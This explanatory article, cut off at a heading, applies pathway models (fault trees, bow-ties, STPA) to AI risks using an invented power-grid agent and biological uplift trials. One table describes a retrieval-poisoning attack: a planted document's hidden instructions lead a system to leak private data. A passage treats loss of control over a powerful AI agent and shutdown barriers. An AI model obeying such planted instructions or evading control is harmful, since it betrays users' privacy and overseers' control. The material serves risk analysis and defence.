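# How AI hazards lead to harm: mapping the causal path, and the hazards that model developers do not control

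## What are a hazard, an event and a harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to very different kinds of damage. A criminal can use an AI model to find a way into a company's computers, and a building full of AI chips can keep a coal plant running longer than its owners intended. Researchers who study these dangers have taken most of their vocabulary from older fields that deal with danger, such as product safety and disaster planning. The vocabulary describes a path in which a source of danger exists, something happens that releases it, and people or things suffer damage. A step-by-step account of such a path is called a pathway model. It is useful because every step is a place where somebody could put a barrier, meaning a safeguard that stops the path there or limits the damage.

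Much of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. One organisation, the model developer, trains such a model, and many others use it for their own purposes. The developer can change the model, but whether harm follows also depends on other people's computers, power stations and decisions.

### The basic terms

The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their manual for people who write safety standards, *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. An event is the occurrence through which a hazard begins to do damage.

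A bottle of caustic drain cleaner under a kitchen sink is a hazard. The event is a toddler opening the bottle and drinking from it, and the harm is the burns to the child's mouth and throat. The bottle can stand there for years without any event. An event can also cause little harm, for example if the child only spills the cleaner on the floor.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, fills in the same three slots for dangers connected with AI. For cyberattacks the result looks like this, next to the kitchen:

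| | In the kitchen | On a computer network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A bottle of caustic drain cleaner | A model with the skill to attack computer systems |
| Event | A toddler opens the bottle and drinks | Somebody carries out an attack with the model's help |
| Harm | Burns to the mouth and throat | Damage to critical infrastructure, broken supply chains |

Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of the harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on whether anyone comes into contact with the hazard, whether the event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. In the kitchen, it depends on whether small children are ever in the room, whether one of them opens the bottle, and whether an adult gets there in time. Moving the bottle to a house that no child visits lowers the risk but doesn't change the hazard.

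In everyday speech, people use "risk" for the bottle, the drinking and the burns alike, and so does a good deal of writing about AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observed that people writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, collected examples, including a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something fails. They themselves describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which wrongly excludes risks that never lead to harm.

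Companies also use a broader standard, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and describes it in terms of risk sources, events, consequences and likelihood. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or together with other things. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives, so a harm is an unwelcome consequence. The standard does not define "hazard". ISO's separate list of risk terms, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), notes that a hazard can be a risk source.

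A hazard is one of several kinds of risk source. In the cyberattack, the criminal's wish for money and the victim's outdated software are also risk sources, because the model's skill would not lead to harm without them. Chin concedes that which risk source to call the "hazard" is partly a matter of choice. Chin uses the term for the model's abilities where possible, because those abilities can serve good ends as well as bad ones.

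For AI, the safety definition of risk suits the problem better than the business one. A company that follows ISO 31000 will record a late product launch as a risk, but it will count a stranger's emptied bank account only if protecting strangers is one of its objectives. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 because the danger from advanced AI extends beyond the developer to society at large. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take the stages of their analysis from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority for the content. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

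Guide 51 defines harm narrowly, as damage to health, property or the environment. Chin also counts emotional harm, financial loss and loss of autonomy (people's ability to run their own lives). AI researchers mostly use "harm" in this wider sense.

### Why an ability is not yet a risk

Developers test their models for dangerous skills and publish the results. Touzet and colleagues write that capabilities "are sources of risks, not risks themselves", and they treat a test score as one of the numbers that go into a risk estimate, much as the strength of the caustic would be for the bottle. A high score does not by itself mean a high risk, because it does not measure who might attack, which target they would choose, or how the attack would turn into damage.

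Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. The skill goes unused if nobody asks the model to look for any. A hospital's security team can use the model to find and repair flaws in the hospital's own systems. An extortion gang can use the same model, with the same test score, to attack those systems and lock the patient records. The target matters as much as the user, because an attack that would close one hospital for a week may barely disrupt another that has up-to-date software and good backups.

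Describing the risk from a hazard requires judging both how severe it is and how likely it is. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model that produces biased text in ways that harm some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", because the results could include physical or mental injuries to several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

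Even careful work can blur the line between a hazard and a harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. (More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic.) But possessing a capability is a hazard, so each expert had to imagine the rest of the path to put a probability on the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different paths. The 21.5% is therefore useful as a measure of how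 worried the experts are, but much less useful for deciding where to put a barrier.

### Exposure and vulnerability

An earthquake on a desert island is a hazard but not a disaster, because nobody lives there and there is nothing to knock down. The example comes from ADRC's *Total Disaster Risk Management*, a collection of good practice from the Asian Disaster Reduction Center. Two ideas from disaster research explain the difference. Exposure is who or what the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly they would be hurt if it did. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a page on the United Nations' disaster-reduction site, puts them into a formula:

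**Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability**

Suppose an earthquake of a certain strength has a 1% chance of striking a town in any given year, the town has 10,000 houses, and such an earthquake would destroy a fifth of them. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.2, or 20 houses a year on average. Halving any one of the three factors halves the expected loss, and reducing any one to zero eliminates it. The town can't change the 1% chance, but it can lower exposure by stopping people from building near the fault, and lower vulnerability by requiring them to brace their walls.

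Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati apply the three factors to AI in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* and find that different systems are dangerous for different reasons. Software that manages road traffic is a large hazard because a malfunction can kill. A system that recommends videos or posts may do little to any one person, but exposure is very high on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A robot in elderly care may be a mild hazard that reaches few people, but those people are especially vulnerable.

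For general-purpose models, the formula helps people think about risk but doesn't measure it. Zanotti and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything people will do with such a model, so nobody can list the misuses. That means nobody knows exactly whom the misuses will reach or how well those people could cope. It is easy to foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but hard to estimate the probability before the model is in wide use. Even for natural disasters, which have long records, PreventionWeb warns that risk models "are only as good as the data used".

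Multiplying the three factors also treats them as independent, but with AI they often are not. Unlike an earthquake, an extortion gang looks for the weakest hospitals, so a vulnerable target is also more likely to be attacked. People also react to risks, and *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) includes a fourth factor, response, which covers preventive and similar measures. The formula still works as a checklist, and it helps people avoid looking only at the model.

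### Who is in the chain, and what control means

The word "hazard" covers more than products. OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, notes that it can also apply to premises, infrastructure and activities, so a data centre that draws a great deal of power can be a hazard just as a model can. Different people own these things and make the decisions about them. Together they form the AI value chain:

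- **Chip and power suppliers** provide the processors and the electricity. They decide how efficient the chips are and which fuels the power stations burn.
- **The model developer** trains the model. It chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can decide not to release the model at all.
- **The deployer** builds the model into a product or service, such as a bank's help desk, and decides who may use it and for what.
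- **The user** gives the model its task, for honest reasons or otherwise.
- **The target** is the person or organisation that the harm would fall on. Targets may never have chosen to use AI, but they often have some say over their own defences.
- **Government** makes rules for everybody else on the list, looks after public services, and deals with other governments.

One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer. Steps close to model development are upstream, and steps close to the harm are downstream.

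A party controls a hazard if it can remove the hazard, or make it much weaker, on its own. The maker of the drain cleaner can sell a milder formula. The parents cannot change the formula, but they can lock the cupboard, which reduces exposure without changing the hazard. Like the maker, a developer controls its own model's skill at attacking computers, because it can try to train the skill away or keep the model in-house. But it cannot repair a water company's old software or settle a dispute between two states.

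Control also depends on the setting. ISO/IEC point out that people can often control risks better in a workplace, with training and protective equipment, than in a home. Similarly, a model's risks may be easier to control when only one bank's trained staff use it than when anyone with a browser can.

Being able to act is also different from having a duty to act. Saeri and colleagues distinguish between who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These may be different parties. Control here refers only to who can address a risk.

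Chin mapped six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; a sudden loss of control over AI; a gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. Chin concluded that many of them lie outside the control of model developers. The hazards alone don't make this obvious, because in four of the six cases Chin names the abilities of AI itself as the hazard, and developers build those abilities. The hazard is energy-hungry data centres in the case of environmental damage, and an unstable international situation in the case of conflict between states. So the conclusion must rest partly on what happens later in the causal path, or on a stricter definition of control than the one above. The question is which of these hazards a model developer could remove by itself, and who could prevent the harm from the others.

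## How do you map the path from a hazard to a harm?

We have to map the whole path from hazard to harm, including the parts that don't involve AI, before we can say which hazards a model developer could remove. Engineers have mapped such paths for missiles, nuclear reactors and spacecraft since the 1960s, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their techniques. An invented example can show how these techniques work.

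A company that runs a regional power grid puts an AI agent in its control room. (An agent is a program, built on a general-purpose model, that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions.) The agent monitors the load on the high-voltage lines and sends commands to the switches. On the fourth day of a heatwave, with air conditioners running all over the region, it disconnects the wrong line. The power shifts to the neighbouring lines, which overload and disconnect automatically to prevent damage, and within minutes the region loses power. The blackout lasts two days, and elderly people die in overheated flats.

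### What a scenario has to contain

Touzet and colleagues list five things that a description of such a path, or scenario, should name. For the grid, they are:

- **The hazard that starts it:** an AI agent that can switch high-voltage lines and sometimes chooses the wrong one.
- **The preconditions:** the heat has pushed demand close to the limit, and the company has no spare lines or power stations.
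- **The intermediate events, in causal order:** the agent sends a wrong command, the engineer on duty doesn't stop it, the line disconnects, the neighbouring lines overload, the region loses power, and the restart takes two days.
- **The barriers that may hold or fail:** the engineer's approval, spare capacity, and a plan for restarting the grid.
- **The final harm:** deaths from heat, spoiled medicines, lost income.

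The intermediate events include what people do as well as what machines do. An engineer being busy with another alarm is a step in the path, just as an overloaded line is. If a scenario includes only "the agent makes a mistake" and "people die", nobody can check the steps in between or see what to fix. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios usually cover only part of the path.

AI companies have put more work into safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a set of scenarios, because the people who write one look for the least evidence that would support their claim and don't need to list every way the system could fail.

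### Backward from the blackout: fault trees

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works back to its causes. Under each event, the analyst writes the events that could cause it and joins them with an AND gate if all of them are necessary, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst stops at causes that need no further breakdown, which are the leaves of the tree.

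Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the technique in 1962, to study the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, according to Rausand (2005). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantifying risk until it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues became the leading guide.

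For the grid, the top event is a blackout of more than a day during a heatwave. It needs all four of the following (an AND gate):

- **The agent sends a wrong command.** Either cause is enough (OR):
  - *model error*: the model misjudges a situation that its data describe correctly
  - *bad data*: a faulty sensor gives the agent a wrong reading
- **Nobody stops the command.** Either cause is enough (OR):
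  - *no approval step*: the company lets the agent act without an engineer's consent
  - *short staffing*: too few engineers are on duty to check commands properly
- **The grid can't cope without the line.** Both causes are necessary (AND):
  - *heatwave*: demand is close to the limit
  - *no spare capacity*: no other lines or power stations can take over
- **The restart takes more than a day.** Either cause is enough (OR):
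  - *short staffing*, again
  - *no restart plan*: nobody has rehearsed how to bring the grid back

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which *An introduction to fault tree analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic failures that result in the top event. A combination is minimal if, when any one failure is missing, the rest are not enough to cause the top event.

To find them, pick one cause from each OR gate. Three gates with two causes each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and all eight also need the heatwave and the lack of spare capacity. But short staffing appears under two of the gates. When too few engineers are on duty, nobody checks the command and the restart is slow as well, so a missing approval step or a missing restart plan adds nothing. In the notation of logic:

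**(no approval step OR short staffing) AND (short staffing OR no restart plan) = short staffing OR (no approval step AND no restart plan)**

Four of the eight combinations therefore contain a superfluous event and drop out. These four remain:

1. Model error, heatwave, no spare capacity, short staffing
2. Bad data, heatwave, no spare capacity, short staffing
3. Model error, heatwave, no spare capacity, no approval step, no restart plan
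4. Bad data, heatwave, no spare capacity, no approval step, no restart plan

Four things have to coincide when the control room is short-staffed, and five when it is fully staffed. Staffing is therefore a sensible place to look first, although a few rare events can be less likely to coincide than many common ones. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets in this way to decide which paths to quantify and add barriers to first.

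The developer of the model can reach only some of the seven leaves:

| Leaf | Could the model developer change it? |
|---|---|
| Model error | Yes, with better training and testing, though probably not to zero |
| Bad data | Hardly. It can train the model to question odd readings, but the sensors belong to the grid company |
| No approval step | In part. It can supply the agent with the approval step switched on, but the company may be able to switch it off |
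| Short staffing | No |
| No spare capacity | No |
| No restart plan | No |
| Heatwave | No, and on the day nobody else can either |

Even if the developer built a model that never misjudged anything, two of the four minimal cut sets would remain, because a faulty sensor could still mislead it. Spare capacity would break all four. It may still be a poor bargain, since power lines cost a great deal and a better model might cost little, but the tree shows that the grid company, unlike the developer, has a barrier against every path in it.

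The developer could also refuse to supply grid operators at all, which would remove its own agent from the tree. If the grid company then bought a rival's agent, "model error" would return to the tree, and another developer would have to deal with it.

A fault tree contains only the causes that analysts thought of. The one for the grid leaves out hackers, and tired engineers who type the wrong command without any help from AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes another difficulty, which is peculiar to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, study how each one fails, and combine the results, but nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts in the same way. An analyst could therefore break "short staffing" down into sick leave, unfilled posts and a badly planned rota,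 but "model error" has to remain a single leaf. An AI system may also fail in a way that no analyst included in the tree.

### Forward from the wrong command: event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs in the other direction. It begins with one initiating event and asks, barrier by barrier, whether each one holds. For the grid, the initiating event is the wrong command:

1. Does an engineer stop the command? If so, nothing happens.
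2. If not, can the other lines carry the load? If so, the lights stay on.
3. If not, does the company restart the grid within a day? If so, the blackout is short. If not, it is long.

Unlike the fault tree, which traced one outcome back to many causes, the event tree follows one event forward to four possible outcomes. This makes it good for showing what each barrier achieves. For example, spare capacity prevents the blackout, whereas a restart plan only shortens it. The event tree also includes near misses, such as when the wrong line disconnects but nobody outside the control room notices. Near misses are useful evidence because they show which barriers had already failed.

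Analysts often combine the two techniques by laying out the sequence as an event tree, then drawing a fault tree for each barrier to find out why it might fail. For example, the fault tree for "Does an engineer stop the command?" contains the two leaves about approval and staffing.

A bow-tie diagram joins both kinds of tree in one picture. The critical event is the knot in the middle, with the causes fanning out to the left and the consequences to the right. The analyst then draws the barriers across the lines: preventive ones on the left, and on the right the ones that limit the damage. If the knot is "the wrong line disconnects", the barriers might be:

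| Barrier | Side of the knot | Who could put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model on simulated grid emergencies | Left | The model developer or the grid company |
| A second sensor on each important line | Left | The grid company |
| An engineer's approval for each command | Left | The grid company |
| Spare lines and power stations | Right | The grid company, perhaps with a regulator's consent |
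| A rehearsed restart plan | Right | The grid company |
| Cooled public halls, and visits to people who live alone | Right | The city government |

The fault tree stops at the blackout, so it omits the cooled halls, which make people less vulnerable to the blackout without changing the blackout itself. A bow-tie diagram is therefore convenient for asking who can prevent what. The developer's only entry is on the left, and after the line fails, limiting the harm depends on others.

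A developer may not control every barrier even when the hazard is the model itself. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram with humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent at the knot. A developer could put up most of the barriers on the left, such as limits on the agent's computing resources. One barrier on the right is an internationally coordinated shutdown, which no company can arrange alone.

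### Starting from the features of the AI system

An analyst has to name the bad outcome before drawing a fault tree, and the initiating event before drawing an event tree. Nobody has a complete list of either for a new general-purpose model. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the search for them more systematic. They sort the features of an AI system into capabilities (what it can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about, such as biochemistry) and affordances (what it can reach and use, such as the internet). They also list the parts of the world that could be harmed, from people's bodies to ecosystems.

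Analysts go through these lists entry by entry. For each one they imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both competence, where the system succeeds at something unwanted, and incompetence, where it fails at something wanted. Then they trace a path with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate these with an attack on a system that looks up information in stored documents:

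| Element | The planted document | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the system | It takes in documents from outside | It can plan switching and has access to the switches |
| Hazard close to that feature | An attacker can slip in a document with hidden instructions | The agent can send a wrong command |
| Intermediate steps | The system stores the document | Nobody stops the command, and the line disconnects |
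| How the damage spreads | The system retrieves the text during a routine query and obeys it | Each overloaded line passes its load to the next |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system sends private data to an outsider | The grid fails |
| Part of the world that suffers | People's privacy and security | Society's infrastructure |

Wisakanto and colleagues give a critical power grid failure caused by AI as an example of a hazard close to the harm. In Guide 51's terms, it would be an event rather than a hazard, because the damage has already begun.

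The fourth and most distinctive element is the set of ways in which damage spreads, which Wisakanto and colleagues call "propagation operators". They catalogue these so that analysts trace harm beyond the first victim. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms add up with every use, hospitals with similar models fail the same patients, and medical practice gradually adapts to the system. In the grid example, the neighbouring companies might use the same model and so be prone to the same mistake on the same hot afternoon, just when each was counting on the others for help.

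Analysts can trace these paths forward from the system's features or backward from the harms, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both. Working backward matters more for hazards outside a developer's control. An analyst who starts from the agent's skills will soon identify the wrong command, but has little reason to ask about spare power lines. Starting from the blackout means having to ask why the grid could not cope and why the restart took so long.

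The method gives up depth for breadth because Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable when the worst paths may be ones that nobody has thought of yet. Their support for the method is modest. Experts who reviewed it liked its structure, but the spreadsheet that guides users through it was still in early testing when they published. The method is a promising way to search, but it has no record of finding what other methods miss.

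### Flowcharts and seven dimensions

Chin uses a simpler diagram. For each of the six catastrophic risks, Chin draws a flowchart of one illustrative scenario, from the hazard to the harm, then discusses which measures could go upstream and which downstream. A reader can understand one of these flowcharts in a minute, while most fault trees take longer.

Alongside the flowcharts, Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions. Here they are with the blackout as an example:

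| Dimension | What it asks | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to do harm? | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Failure |
| Entity | Does the risk come from humans, from AI, or from both? | Both |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent, or from several interacting? | One agent |
| Linearity | Do the steps follow in a line, or through feedback and cascades? | Non-linear |
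| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved, or spill over to others? | Spills over |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a result of some earlier effect? | First-order |

The dimensions help with choosing measures. Chin attaches measures to most of the possible answers, such as customer identity checks for intentional misuse and incident investigations for accidents. The same measure can therefore apply to dissimilar risks that share an answer. The flowchart adds measures that fit only one scenario, such as the spare power line.

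The scheme works less well on reach. Chin calls a risk "internalized" if its consequences fall mostly on people or organisations directly involved in the chain of activity, and "externalized" if they extend to others. Chin labels biological and cyber attacks as internalized. But people who catch a released disease, and patients of a hospital that loses its computers, took no part in building the model, using it or planning the attack, so these harms are externalized by Chin's own definition. Chin also labels a sudden loss of control over AI that ends in human extinction as internalized, although most of the people killed would have had no part in the chain of activity either.

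If the target of an attack counts as part of the chain, the label might fit a bank that loses its own money, but it still doesn't fit a contagious disease. Chin labels only environmental damage and conflict between states as externalized, the two cases in which the hazard is not an ability of AI. The label therefore seems to depend on the kind of hazard rather than on who gets hurt. Chin attaches special measures, such as impact assessments, only to externalized risks, so anyone who followed the labels would skip those measures for an engineered pandemic.

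In Chin's text, the order of a gradual loss of control is "variable", but in the summary table it is "first-order". Sorting risks by hand can easily produce inconsistencies like this. Chin also acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, so the labels are better treated as prompts for discussion than as findings.

The flowcharts have a different limit, which Chin acknowledges. Each shows one scenario, and others may be just as plausible. In the grid example, most people would say that the model makes a mistake and an overworked engineer misses it. A flowchart of that story corresponds to the first of the four minimal cut sets. Because it would leave out the faulty sensor, a reader might conclude that a better model would prevent the blackout.

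### When the path runs in a circle

Fault trees, event trees and simple flowcharts all run in one direction, but causes can form a loop. Suppose the agent works well for a year. The engineers approve hundreds of its commands, never find a mistake, and stop reading them closely. The managers take a year without rejections as proof that the agent is reliable, and cut a control-room job. The remaining engineers have even less time to check, so they are even less likely to catch a mistake, and the agent's record looks better still.

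Nothing has broken, and everybody has responded sensibly to what they could see. The fault tree includes "short staffing" as a leaf, but it can't show how the agent's good record led to it, because a tree cannot contain a loop. It also treats the leaves as independent, although the same heat that drives up demand can damage a sensor and make an engineer too ill to work.

Safety engineers met this problem long before AI agents. As Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) recount in *From Silos to Systems*, early methods explained an accident as a chain of broken components and human errors, and this became less adequate as software made systems more complex. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, which people and machines maintain by keeping one another within limits. Leveson and John Thomas turned the idea into System-Theoretic Process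 Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. **Decide what to prevent.** The analysts list the losses that matter to the people involved and the hazards that could lead to them (STPA has its own definition of "hazard"). They also draw a boundary around what the people and machines in the study can control. In Rismani and colleagues' example, a firm that repairs a roof can put a fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's.
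2. **Draw who controls what.** The diagram shows controllers, the processes they control, the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Each has a picture of the situation in mind, or in memory, and that picture can be wrong.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts ask of every command how it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Ask why.** They look for the reasons behind each unsafe command, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the situation, and write requirements to rule them out.

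In the control room, the managers decide how many engineers work a shift and what the agent may do. The engineers approve or reject the agent's commands, the agent operates the switches, and the sensors report back. Step three uses a fixed set of questions, which Mylius (2025) sets out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Applied to one command, "the engineer rejects the agent's proposal", they give:

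| How a command can be unsafe | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer approves a wrong proposal out of habit |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The engineer rejects a proposal that would have relieved an overloaded line |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rejection arrives after the line has disconnected |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The engineer blocks the agent for the whole afternoon, and nobody takes over its work |

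Here the engineer's check can also cause the blackout, if the agent was right and the engineer was wrong, whereas in the fault tree it could only help. Step four then goes back to the circle, where the managers received feedback on how often the engineers approved the agent's commands but not on how carefully they read them. One remedy would be to occasionally add a deliberately wrong proposal to the queue, without connecting it to the switches, and see whether anyone catches it.

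Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three real AI systems: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and tools that turn text into images for storyboards. They found that the steps needed few changes. In the hospital, much depended on whether doctors may ignore an alarm or must act on it, because if they must act, the software controls the doctor. The study also shows a limit to what developers control even during development, since they choose a model's training data and design but not what it learns from them.

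These cases show that STPA can be used on AI, but not that it finds more than a fault tree would, because Rismani and colleagues did not compare the two. Mylius cites more direct evidence from a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google reported that identifying the flaws they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA need not take a prohibitive amount of staff time, though the trial concerned the reliability of online services and the estimate is Google's own.

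STPA still takes time and training, and different analysts can draw different diagrams of the same control room. It is also qualitative, so it can show that an engineer might approve a wrong command out of habit, but not how often that will happen. Mylius replies that numbers are hard to get anyway for events without precedent, but a grid company with money for only one new barrier will still want to know which path is more likely.

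STPA's more basic limit is that it describes every relationship as command and feedback. Rismani and colleagues note that this leaves out much of how people interact, such as joint decisions and social influence. The method suits a control room, where an engineer can overrule an agent and a manager can overrule the engineer, but it suits rivals less well. Two companies racing to install the same agent put pressure on each other, but neither takes orders from the other. An analyst can show a regulator controlling both companies, but only if one exists.

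## How could a model's biological knowledge contribute to an attack?

In the power grid example, the model was one of several causes of the blackout. In a biological attack, the deliberate release of a disease-causing germ or a toxin, researchers usually put the model's own knowledge at the start of the causal path. This is the clearest case of an ability as a hazard. Chin names a model with such knowledge as the hazard, the release as the event, and mass injury and death as the harm. The same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, so removing it from a model would also make the model less useful for that work.

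As of 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a new route to a biological weapon. The concern is that AI makes the steps of existing routes easier. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a task. Uplift could come from chatbots, which explain and advise, or from biological design tools, which are specialised models that design biological molecules. Chin's flowchart begins with a design tool, but the main trials have tested chatbots, so there is less evidence about design tools.

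### From intent to response

The path has seven stages:

| Stage | What AI might change | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Probably little, though an easier path might tempt people who would have given up | How many people want to cause mass death |
| Planning | It can summarise research, compare options and point out mistakes | Whether the user can recognise bad advice |
| Acquiring materials | It can help the user work out what to look for | Money, suppliers' checks, and screening by companies that make DNA to order |
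| Production | It can give advice when something goes wrong | Hands-on skill, equipment and time |
| Release | It can help with logistics | Opportunity, and the work of police and intelligence services |
| Spread | Little, unless it helped to design the germ | Whether the disease is contagious, and how many people are immune |
| Response | It can help health services notice an outbreak and develop treatments | Hospitals, vaccines, and people's willingness to follow advice |

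An attacker has to get through all of the first five stages, so a fault tree would place them under an AND gate. Even a perfect plan is useless to someone who can't obtain the materials. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, whereas a biological attack takes materials, equipment and laboratory work.

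The stages are easier for a government than for a lone attacker, because a government can hire scientists and build laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defence. The analysts argue that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred instead.

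### The anthrax letters of 2001

In 2001, anthrax sent through the United States mail killed five people and infected 17 others. According to Chin, investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the specialist skill to produce the material. Chin worries that AI could let people with less knowledge and fewer resources carry out a similar attack.

The case supports only part of that worry. A chatbot can supply some of the knowledge needed for an attack, but not the laboratory. Safeguards on a chatbot would have made no difference in 2001, because the perpetrator already knew what to do.

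The letters are also a poor guide to how bad an attack could be. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the letters harmed only the people they exposed, and the path had almost no "spread" stage. With a contagious disease, the number of victims would depend much more on how quickly health services noticed and responded. Chin's own threshold for a catastrophe is on the order of several million deaths, far more than the letters could have caused.

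### What novices can do at a computer

The first controlled trials found little uplift. In early 2024 OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The participants with GPT-4 gave slightly better answers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Models have improved a lot since then. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But this comparison doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what a person can do with the model.

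*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them either AI or only the internet, usually for one long task. The AI models dated from the first half of 2025.

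Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI also scored higher than experts who had only the internet. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models.

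The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. More experienced users might do better. Refusals were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that put novices in a real laboratory, whereas the work just described took place on a screen. The paper calls it the largest trial of its kind. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

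The researchers randomly divided 153 people, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

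| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the core task on which AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance. The second narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it if one counts only the people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

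Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. Their best estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

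The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, so its main result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also covers only part of the path. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory with materials supplied, so they did not have to buy anything or avoid attention. They did the tasks separately and never combined them into a whole project. These conditions made the trial easier than a real attack, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks and would now have better models.

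### Was it clumsy hands or bad advice?

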